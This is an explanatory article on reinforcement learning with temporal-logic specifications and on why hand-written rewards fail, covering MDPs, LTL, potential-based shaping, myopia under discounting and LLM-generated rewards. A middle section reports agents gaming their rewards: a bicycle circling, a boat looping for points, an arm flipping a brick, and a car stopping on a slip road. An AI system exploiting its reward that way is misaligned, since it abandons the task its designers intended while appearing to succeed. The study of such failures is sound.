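# Reinforcement learning from temporal-logic specifications, and why reward design fails for long-horizon tasks

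## Rewards and temporal-logic formulas as two ways to state a task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a real one, and changes its behaviour according to how well its earlier attempts went. Someone has to define what counts as doing well, usually with a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number at each step. A smaller line of research instead uses a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. Each attempt by the agent either satisfies the formula or violates it.

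### Environments, policies and rewards

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the agent starts and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. In the running example of *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a robot moves around a warehouse, a state is its position on the floor, and an action is a velocity. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

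The agent does not know the transition probabilities at first, so it has to estimate them, explicitly or implicitly, by acting. Most algorithms use a simulator with one command that resets the environment to a starting state and another that takes an action and returns the next state.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions the agent went through. Because the environment is partly random, the same policy can produce many trajectories, some more likely than others.

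A reward function gives a number for each state and action. The usual score for a whole trajectory is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a robot gets +1 for delivering a box and −0.3 for bumping into a shelf. On a short route, it bumps a shelf at step 1 and delivers the box at step 3, for a return of 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.9³ × 1 = 0.459. On a longer route, it touches nothing and delivers the box at step 10, for a return of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Training would favour the short route. If the penalty were 0.5, the short route's return would fall to 0.279 and training would favour the longer one. A designer can't tell from the instruction "deliver the box without hitting anything" that the penalty should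 be 0.5 rather than 0.3.

### Linear temporal logic

Temporal logic entered computer science as a tool for checking software. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove programs correct, including operating systems, which have no final output to check because they should never halt. Pnueli reduced correctness to two main notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution, for instance that two programs never use the same protected resource at once. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will later follow, for instance that every request to the operating system eventually gets a response. The definitions covered any system that moves in discrete steps, and Pnueli mentioned robot-driving programs in passing. Pnueli left aside whether the response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

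Reinforcement-learning researchers mostly use a version called linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state. For the warehouse robot, let g stand for "the robot is at the target" and o for "the robot is touching an obstacle". A labelling function takes a state and returns the propositions that are true in it. This function can be a very simple program. For example, one proposition in the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues is true when the state lies within distance 1 of a chosen point.

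Someone still has to write the labelling function, and most of this literature assumes that it exists and returns a label in every state. That assumption is reasonable for a robot with known coordinates but much stronger for one with only a camera. In an article for Communications of the ACM (2026), the same four authors list raw perceptual input among the problems for future work.

Formulas combine propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with four temporal operators:

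- G φ, "always φ": φ holds now and at every later step. G ¬o means that the robot never touches an obstacle.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds now or at some later step. F g means that the robot reaches the target sooner or later.
- X φ, "next φ": φ holds one step from now. X g means that the robot will be at the target after its next move.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it. ¬o U g means that the robot reaches the target and touches no obstacle on the way.

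F φ abbreviates "true until φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, because φ always holds if there is no step at which it fails.

Many textbook reinforcement learning problems can be written as very short temporal-logic formulas. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the first three in the table below. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives the other two, whose propositions are renamed here for legibility.

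| Problem | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole: move a cart so that the pole hinged to it does not fall | G up | The pole always stays up |
| Mountain-Car: get a car to the top of a hill | F goal | The car eventually reaches the goal |
| Pendulum: swing a pendulum up and hold it there | F G up | From some step on, the pendulum stays up |
| Taxi: collect a passenger, then deliver the passenger | F (collected ∧ F delivered) | The pick-up happens, and the delivery happens after it |
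| 4×3 grid: reach one corner of a small grid past a bad square | ¬bad U goal | The agent avoids the bad square until it reaches the goal |

The order of the operators matters. A pendulum that spins forever satisfies G F up, because it always returns to upright, but it violates F G up, because it never stays there.

### Checking a formula against a trajectory

Jothimurugan and colleagues write the warehouse task as F g ∧ G ¬o, which means that the robot must eventually reach the target and always avoid obstacles. Suppose a robot crosses open floor at steps 0 and 1, reaches the target at step 2, backs into a shelf at step 3, and then stands on open floor forever. The table shows which formulas hold for the trajectory from each step onward.

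| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | none | g | o | none |
| F g | true | true | true | false | false |
| G ¬o | false | false | false | false | true |
| F g ∧ G ¬o | false | false | false | false | false |
| ¬o U g | true | true | true | false | false |

The column for step 0 shows whether the whole trajectory satisfies each formula. F g is true because g holds at step 2, and G ¬o is false because o holds at step 3. The formula "F g and G ¬o" is therefore false, so the trajectory fails.

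The last row has a different verdict because ¬o U g restricts the robot only until it arrives, and the collision at step 3 happens after that. Both formulas could be described in English as "get to the target without hitting anything", so a designer has to decide which one the warehouse needs.

### Satisfaction probability as the objective

A formula assigns 1 to each trajectory that satisfies it and 0 to every other trajectory. The average of these values over the trajectories that a policy can produce is the policy's satisfaction probability. For a policy π, a formula φ and a labelling function L, this probability is P(L(w) ⊨ φ), where w is a random sequence of states produced by π and ⊨ means "satisfies". It replaces expected return as the quantity that the best policy maximizes.

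The new objective ignores some differences that would change a return. Under F g, a robot that arrives at step 3 does as well as one that arrives at step 3,000. Under G ¬o, touching one shelf is as bad as touching a hundred. The best action can also depend on the past. If the task is to visit a place and then come back, the right move in the corridor between the start and that place depends on whether the robot has already made its visit, and a reward based only on the current state and action can't take that into account.

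Formulas differ in how much of a trajectory one must see to judge it. For a finite-horizon formula, some fixed number of steps H is always enough. Yang and colleagues give the example a ∧ X a, "a holds now and at the next step", which requires two steps. Every other formula is infinite-horizon, including F goal. If the car has not reached the goal after a million steps, it may still do so later, so no finite record can show that it has failed. For G up, a finite record can show that the pole has fallen, but even a million upright steps do not prove that it will stay up. For F G up, no finite record can show either success or failure.

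Most practical tasks have a deadline or could be given one, so they can be stated over a finite horizon, as in "reach the target within H steps". Plain LTL is clumsy for these tasks. Stating that "a" holds for 100 steps takes a formula with 100 terms, one per step, so researchers have designed more compact languages. Infinite-horizon formulas remain the natural choice for tasks with no end, such as repeatedly monitoring an area.

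### Stating the task and guiding the learner

The main argument for formulas, made by Jothimurugan and colleagues, is that reward engineering, the craft of writing reward functions, "conflates two distinct problems". One is task specification, which means stating what the agent should accomplish. The other is reward shaping, which means choosing intermediate rewards that will help the agent learn to accomplish it.

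In the warehouse example, the designer must decide whether the robot earns its reward after each box or only after several, and how much to penalize a misplaced box or a collision. If the robot is rewarded only for avoiding obstacles, it may never move. If the reward for delivery is too large, it may take dangerous shortcuts. The reward function may also need extra variables, such as a record of which rooms still contain boxes. Some of these decisions are about what the warehouse owner wants and others are about how the robot learns, but they all go into the same function, so raising a reward to speed up learning also changes the task.

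Two reward functions for one simple task show the difference. A robot must reach region B within H steps. The first function gives 1 at the end if the robot succeeded and 0 otherwise. This states the task exactly, because the expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying the specification. The same construction works for any finite-horizon formula, provided the reward can depend on the whole trajectory. But the reward is sparse and gives the robot very poor guidance. Until the robot reaches B by chance, every attempt scores 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between failures.

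The second function's reward at each step is minus the distance to B, so every move now brings feedback. But this changes the task. For example, a robot might start one metre from B with a wall in between, and the way round might take 50 steps at an average distance of five metres from B. Over 100 steps, going round and staying in B scores −250, while standing still scores −100, so the policy that never reaches B gets the higher total.

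When the task is stated as a formula, the designer only has to define success. The learning algorithm handles the guidance, which it can do by automatically translating the formula into shaped rewards or by using the formula's structure to split the task into parts. The guidance may still be bad, but the formula provides a separate standard for judging the result. If training goes poorly, an engineer can change the guidance without changing the definition of success.

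Littman and colleagues had reached a similar view for a different reason. They agreed that rewards are an excellent way to control an agent, but objected that a reward function that produces the right behaviour in one environment may produce the wrong behaviour in another. They compared the reward function to a program and the environment to its input, and wanted the same program to work on every input.

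In their example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first passes through a bad state for one step, then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, and traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p. The task is to reach the goal without entering a bad state, written ¬b U g. The first action never achieves this and the second does with probability 1 − p, so the second is the right choice for every p below 1.

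The same task can be stated with rewards of +1 for the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The first action carries a certain penalty of r for its one step in a bad state. Staying in a bad state forever carries a penalty of r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ⋯) = 5r, so the second action has an expected penalty of 5pr. With p = 0.1 this is 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 leads to the right choice, the second action. With p = 0.3 it is 1.5r, which is more than the first action's penalty, so no value of r works because increasing r only widens the gap.

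A discounted sum counts visits to bad states, while the task depends on whether the agent visits any. A smaller γ or different penalties for the two bad states would fix the reward at p = 0.3, but both changes require the designer to know the slip probability or the layout of the environment, which the agent is supposed to learn. The temporal-logic formula, by contrast, is the same for every p.

Littman and colleagues think rewards work best when every outcome has a value in one unit, such as money, time or energy. If a scuffed wall costs forty dollars, a reward function can weigh that against the cost of a late delivery, whereas a formula that forbids scuffs doesn't allow the trade-off. Rewards become difficult to design when outcomes have no such common value and the designer has to make one up.

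Language models have since taken over part of this work. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that hand-written reward functions are laborious to build, hard to tune and often out of line with the designer's intent, and that newer systems generate and refine reward code from plain-language instructions. These systems typically improve the code using coarse signals such as success rates. The designer is spared much of the shaping but still needs a specification, because computing a success rate requires a test for success, and a formula is one way to write that test.

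Proponents of temporal-logic specifications note in Communications of the ACM that the user must supply an appropriate formula, so the user can still misstate the task, but in the formula instead of the reward. They also expect little benefit when the task has no logical structure to exploit. If a robot only has to reach one region and the hard part is the manoeuvring, a reward function can easily state that goal, and the formula F goal does not make the manoeuvres easier to learn.

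## Trained agents that earned reward for the wrong behaviour

The robot that stands still one metre from region B, because going round the wall would earn it less reward, is an invented example, but researchers have recorded the same kind of failure in real training runs. In each of the three cases below, the training algorithm worked as intended, and the agent learned to earn reward without doing the task.

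### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, gave an agent the two tasks of keeping a simulated bicycle upright and riding it to a goal. At each step the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of the tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean.

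An agent learned to balance a bicycle from a simple penalty for falling over when balancing was its only task. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

The two researchers added a reward for riding the bicycle towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The researchers explained that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned reward for the half or so of each lap spent heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away, so it could keep accumulating reward by circling.

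### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The intended task was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around it. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored highly would also finish the race.

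The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, no boat could have scored as much by completing the course in the normal way. More training would not have helped, because finishing the race earned less reward.

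### An arm that flipped the brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. They first used a reward of 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, which matches the task exactly. The arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then stack it.

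They therefore added rewards for intermediate stages. In the final version, the arm earns 0.125 for having its fingers near the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. Further terms grow smoothly as the fingers approach the brick and as the brick approaches its place. With the grasping reward alone, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching made that faster, but the arm learned to stack only with the full set of terms.

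Popov and colleagues ran into several failures while designing these terms. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The grasping reward depended on the position of a reference point on the brick, and they had chosen the wrong point. A flip could earn the grasping reward by raising one part of the brick without lifting the whole brick, and it is much easier to discover than a grasp.

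In another failure, the arm grasped the brick properly but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Under the final reward values, holding the brick earns between 0.25 and 0.5 per step, depending on how close the brick is to its target position, so holding it for all 150 steps would earn at most 75. Policies whose total reward averaged more than 100 reliably stacked the brick, so stacking earned more than holding. But until the arm had completed a stack, letting go of the brick had only ever reduced its reward.

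Popov and colleagues also guided the arm without changing the reward. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by a trained controller, so the arm often began close to a finished stack. The simple 1-or-0 reward was then enough, and the arm learned the full task in one million steps, less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. This method separates the task from the guidance, as Jothimurugan and colleagues argue for, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

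### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle and the arm both received bonuses for things that normally happen on the way to success. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

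γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer makes that term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal or nearly optimal.

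Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy score highest. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not have this form.

Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle on a line of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last one. Every move between positions costs 1, the move onto the goal pays 100, and there is no discounting. The table compares three reward rules. In the third, the positions have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has a potential of 0. (Klassen's potentials are all higher by 9, which gives the same bonuses.)

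| Reward rule | One step towards the goal | One step away | Round trip of one step each way | Straight run from the far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potential-based bonus | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

Under the second rule, every round trip adds 1 to the total, so the bicycle can always earn more by making another one before heading to the goal. Under the third rule, the step back cancels the bonus for the step forward, and a round trip lowers the total by 2, as it did with no bonus. Steps towards the goal still earn more than steps away, so the bonus still guides the learner. With discounting, a round trip earns the same total bonus as standing still for two steps.

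The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based bonuses on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based ones sped up learning only marginally. However, the potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to scale, which saves some tuning.

### When the base reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. DeepMind (2020) presents the boat race as a shaping failure, in which the points for hitting targets changed the optimal policy because they were not potential-based. This diagnosis assumes an underlying reward for finishing the race, but in OpenAI's account the score was the only reward. If the researchers had turned the target points into potential-based bonuses, the underlying reward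 would have been zero everywhere and all policies would have been equally good, so they would still have had to write a reward for finishing.

Potential-based shaping would only partly fix the brick example. Suppose the base reward is given only for a finished stack, and the reward for grasping becomes a potential-based bonus. Any bonus the arm gained by flipping the brick would be subtracted later, so stacking would remain the best policy. Early in training, however, the bonus would still steer the arm towards flipping. If the test for a finished stack used the wrong reference point, shaping would also leave that error in place.

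A temporal-logic formula does not prevent that last mistake either. If the labelling function measures the wrong point on the brick, a flipped brick satisfies "eventually lifted".

### How practitioners design rewards

The three failures are anecdotes, and the researchers noticed all of them. Two studies looked at how people design rewards more generally.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 rewarded both outcomes and rules of thumb, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely had shaped rewards, and none of those eight distinguished the part of the reward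 that defined the task from the part that was guidance.

The total reward of particular trips could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven of those nine gave a higher total to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

They then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a reward function gives +1 for a completed trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving then beats parking as long as the car completes more than ten trips per crash, which is a terrible safety record. Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points of the nine reward functions into kilometres per crash and compared them with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine required the car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would still favour driving over parking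 for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

A realistic crash penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive, because a beginner crashes constantly and would correctly learn that not driving earns more reward. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A single fixed penalty is used both to help a beginner learn and to describe acceptable driving, and those purposes require different values.

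Eight of the ten research teams described their design process in correspondence, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until the result was satisfactory. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward function this way.

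Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards. Most were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. The environment was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it became thirsty with probability 0.1. Its task was to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

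The participants could have stated the task exactly with a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of them added shaping. 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy did not do the task in every layout of the grid. When food and water lay in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions were correct, but only 47% were correct when they lay in opposite corners. Littman and colleagues had complained that a reward that works in one environment can fail in another, and in this study moving the water source was enough to make some reward functions fail.

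One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (1.0), being both is worst (−1.0), and being only hungry (0.3) is better than being only thirsty (−0.35). Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. On the smaller of the study's two grids, food and water can be nine steps apart. An agent at the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns about 10 points. It then loses 9 points walking back to the water hungry and thirsty, and earns at most 2.7 on the next walk to the food. By this rough calculation, the 28-step cycle earns less than 4 points, while drinking for 28 steps earns up to 8.4.

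Most participants (83%) set their rewards by ranking states in this way. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, even though the algorithm maximizes the total. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the incorrect reward functions.

Trial and error also led people to fit reward functions to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and settled on one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded an earlier one that did far better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did the task after training on them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

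These results come from one-hour sessions in one toy environment, so the percentages would probably differ for an engineering team with months to work on the problem. But the environment was also far simpler than any such a team would face, and the participants had to choose only four numbers.

### Wrong rewards and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a small error in a reward function matters less as agents improve. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each environment and nine faulty substitutes, or proxies. Some proxies gave a component the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured speed only near a junction. The researchers trained agents on the proxies and scored them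 by the true rewards. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks.

For five of the nine proxies, agents that were better at earning the proxy reward did worse on the true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one example, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favours short journeys, but the agent is trained on a proxy that favours a high average speed across all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. If 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second while one stands still, the average speed is 28.5. If all 20 slow to 25 to let the car in, the average is only 25. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the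 car never merges, even though it never completes its journey.

Testing the proxies on ordinary behaviour would not have revealed most of these problems, because the proxy and the true reward were usually strongly positively correlated, even for the agents that ended up exploiting the difference. A wrong proxy did not always do harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and their true score also rose, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start of the level.

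Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. The experiment does show that a reward can pass its tests with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one. I expect the same of a badly written formula, since a stronger agent is better at finding unintended ways to satisfy it.

### Rewards written by language models

The strongest alternative to temporal logic is to keep the reward function but have a language model write it. The best-known system of this kind, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), gives GPT-4 the environment's source code and a one-line description of the task. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code, and the system trains an agent on each. A separate fitness function then scores the trained agents on the task itself. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a record of how each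 of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Eureka runs five rounds of this search and repeats the whole search five times per environment, for a total of up to 400 training runs.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of hands. Its reward functions matched or beat those of the human experts who designed the tasks on 24 of the 29, and the average improvement was 52%. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which slightly favoured the experts. After training on easier tasks first, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, which nobody had achieved before with hand-written rewards.

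This is strong evidence that people no longer need to write shaping terms by hand. They still have to define success, and in these tests the benchmarks' human designers had supplied the fitness function. For the 20 two-handed tasks it was 1 for success and 0 for failure, the same pass-or-fail result that a temporal-logic formula gives. Eureka is therefore an alternative to temporal logic only as a source of guidance. It finds that guidance by searching through hundreds of training runs, while logic-based methods derive it from the structure of the formula.

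Systems that search for reward functions still have weaknesses. A system that revises only its latest attempt loses its better rewards when a round produces worse ones, so *R²E* (2026) keeps a permanent pool of the best. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) points to reward terms that accompany success without causing it. For example, a language model asked for a reward for lifting a pot may include the speed at which the pot rises. According to the same paper, most of these systems still choose between rewards by trial and error, as people do.

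*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) examines rewards that Anthropic's model Claude wrote for simulated walking robots. One reward for a humanoid gives 3.5 × speed × uprightness × heading, with the speed term squashed to at most 1. It adds up to 1.0 for being upright, 0.8 for facing the right way and 0.5 for the right height, and subtracts 8 if the attempt ends early. If uprightness, heading and height are scored from 0 to 1, a robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 per step. A robot taking its first clumsy steps, with a speed term of 0.3, scores of 0.6 for uprightness and heading, and a full score for height, earns about 1.96 and risks the penalty for falling. Walking well would earn far more than standing, but the first attempts at walking earn less. A successful design in the same work rewarded forward speed as a separate term.

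The most detailed measurements come from Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They mostly used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to write shaping rewards for grid puzzles such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Two kinds of error recurred. In "reward flooding", the agent collects intermediate rewards whether or not it completes the task. In the other, the model misinterprets the environment's data fields or actions.

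A shaping reward that the model wrote in one attempt could be worse than no shaping. On a puzzle about crossing a gap in a lava field, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with the model's reward. On a small key-and-door puzzle, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%. Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its reward up to three times, using results from short training runs and a list of known errors. On a larger key-and-door puzzle, where agents without shaping succeeded 2.3% of the time, the revised rewards raised success to 97.6%. On a puzzle with a corridor of rooms, success rose from 31.2% with one attempt to 86.7% with revisions, although results varied widely between runs.

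Much of the benefit seems to come from the list of errors, and less from the revising. When the model saw the same warnings before its first attempt, the advantage of revision depended on the puzzle and the model. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on two puzzles with Haiku 4.5 and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Using the same number of calls to generate four independent reward functions and keeping the best was also competitive. These rewards also need not be potential-based, so the policy that maximises even a successful one is not guaranteed to be the best policy for the task.

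The revision process also needs a separate test of success. One of its automatic checks warns of flooding when an agent earns a high reward but succeeds less than 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried the method on two simulated robots, a runner and a hopper, whose tasks have no yes-or-no definition of success. The check raised false alarms on these tasks, which gave the model misleading advice about rewards that had nothing wrong with them. Tracking whether the total reward was rising removed one source of false alarms but did not reliably improve running or hopping.

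## A four-state example in which discounting prefers a gamble to a certain success

The bicycle, the boat and the robot arm had rewards that paid for the wrong thing. A reward that pays only for reaching the goal can still train the wrong policy, because discounting makes a late success worth less than an early one. If the delay is long enough, an agent earns more by risking permanent failure than by taking a slow route that always works. Researchers call this short-sightedness myopia. (An agent that learns one subtask at a time can be myopic in another way, by choosing a subgoal from which it can't continue.)

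### The gamble and the waiting route

Jothimurugan and colleagues show the problem in an environment with four states. The agent starts in s₀, the goal is s₁, and only the first action matters:

- Action a₁ is a gamble. It leads straight to the goal with probability 0.5, and otherwise to s₃, a dead end that the agent can never leave.
- Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, s₂. At each step there, whatever the agent does, it moves to the goal with probability ε and otherwise stays where it is.

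An agent that reaches the goal stays there. The task is F s₁, "eventually reach s₁", and the gamble satisfies it with probability 0.5. The waiting route satisfies it with probability 1, because the chance of still being in s₂ after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Action a₂ is therefore the right choice for every ε above zero.

The obvious reward for this task is 1 for each step at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A successful gamble reaches the goal at step 1 and earns γ + γ² + γ³ + ⋯ = γ/(1 − γ). Since only half of the gambles succeed, the expected return is

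γ / [2(1 − γ)].

On the waiting route, the agent enters s₂ at step 1 and reaches the goal at step k with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻²ε, where k is at least 2. From then on it earns γᵏ/(1 − γ). Adding up these returns, each multiplied by its probability, gives

εγ²/(1 − γ) × [1 + γ(1 − ε) + γ²(1 − ε)² + ⋯] = εγ² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, the gamble scores 49.5 and the waiting route about 32.8. An agent trained on this reward will gamble, and it will fail half the time at a task it could always complete.

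The waiting route has the higher return only if ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ. For γ = 0.99 this threshold is 1/99. The average wait in s₂ is 1/ε steps, so the agent will wait only if that average is shorter than 99 steps.

| ε | Average wait in steps | Return of the waiting route at γ = 0.99 | Return of the gamble at γ = 0.99 | Waiting wins if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 89.9 | 49.5 | 0.909 |
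| 0.02 | 50 | 65.8 | 49.5 | 0.980 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 32.8 | 49.5 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 49.5 | 0.999 |

In the last row, even a gamble with a 10% chance of success would return 9.9 and beat the waiting route.

A designer who knew ε could pick a large enough γ from the last column. But the agent is supposed to learn ε, and for any γ below 1 there is some smaller ε at which the gamble has the higher discounted return.

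Another option is to punish failure. A reward of −1 for each step in the dead end lowers the gamble's expected return to 0, so waiting has the higher return for every ε. But if the gamble succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, it earns 0.8 × 99 − 0.2 × 99 = 59.4, which exceeds 32.8. A larger penalty would fix that case too, but a gamble with high enough odds of success would still beat waiting.

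### Why no discounted reward works in every environment

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that every discounted reward has this problem. They considered translations from a formula to a reward and a discount factor. A translation may use the states, actions, starting state and labelling function, but not the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. It preserves optimality if, for all possible transition probabilities, every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula. They proved that no translation preserves optimality for "eventually", and noted that a similar proof covers "always".

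The proof uses the same four states but leaves the probabilities unspecified. Suppose some reward with values between 0 and 1 gives the right answer in every case.

1. Take an environment where a₁ always reaches the goal and s₂ is a trap with no way out. The reward must give the run that reaches the goal a higher return than the run that stays in s₂. Call the difference d.
2. Because of discounting, all the rewards from step t onwards add up to at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Choose t so large that this is no more than half of d.
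3. Now let s₂ lead to the goal, but so rarely that the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The waiting route now succeeds with probability 1, yet its expected return has risen by little more than half of d at most.
4. Finally, let a₁ fail once in a very long while. It keeps nearly all of its return, so it still scores higher than waiting. But it is now the worse choice, because it sometimes fails and waiting never does.

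With the simple reward and γ = 0.99, d is 99 and t is 70. Anything after the first 70 steps is worth at most half as much as an immediate success.

The argument does not depend on how the reward at each step is calculated, so giving the reward function a memory of the agent's entire history does not help.

The theorem doesn't rule out that a suitable discount factor may exist for each particular environment. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) relies on tuning the discount factor in this way when it builds rewards for LTL formulas. Alur and colleagues also showed that the average reward per step, with no discounting, preserves optimality for plain "eventually" and "always".

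### Changing the deadline or the discount

Other researchers have changed the task or which steps are discounted. The table shows the two routes' scores under several objectives when ε = 0.005. All discounted objectives use a discount factor of 0.99.

| Objective | Gamble | Waiting route |
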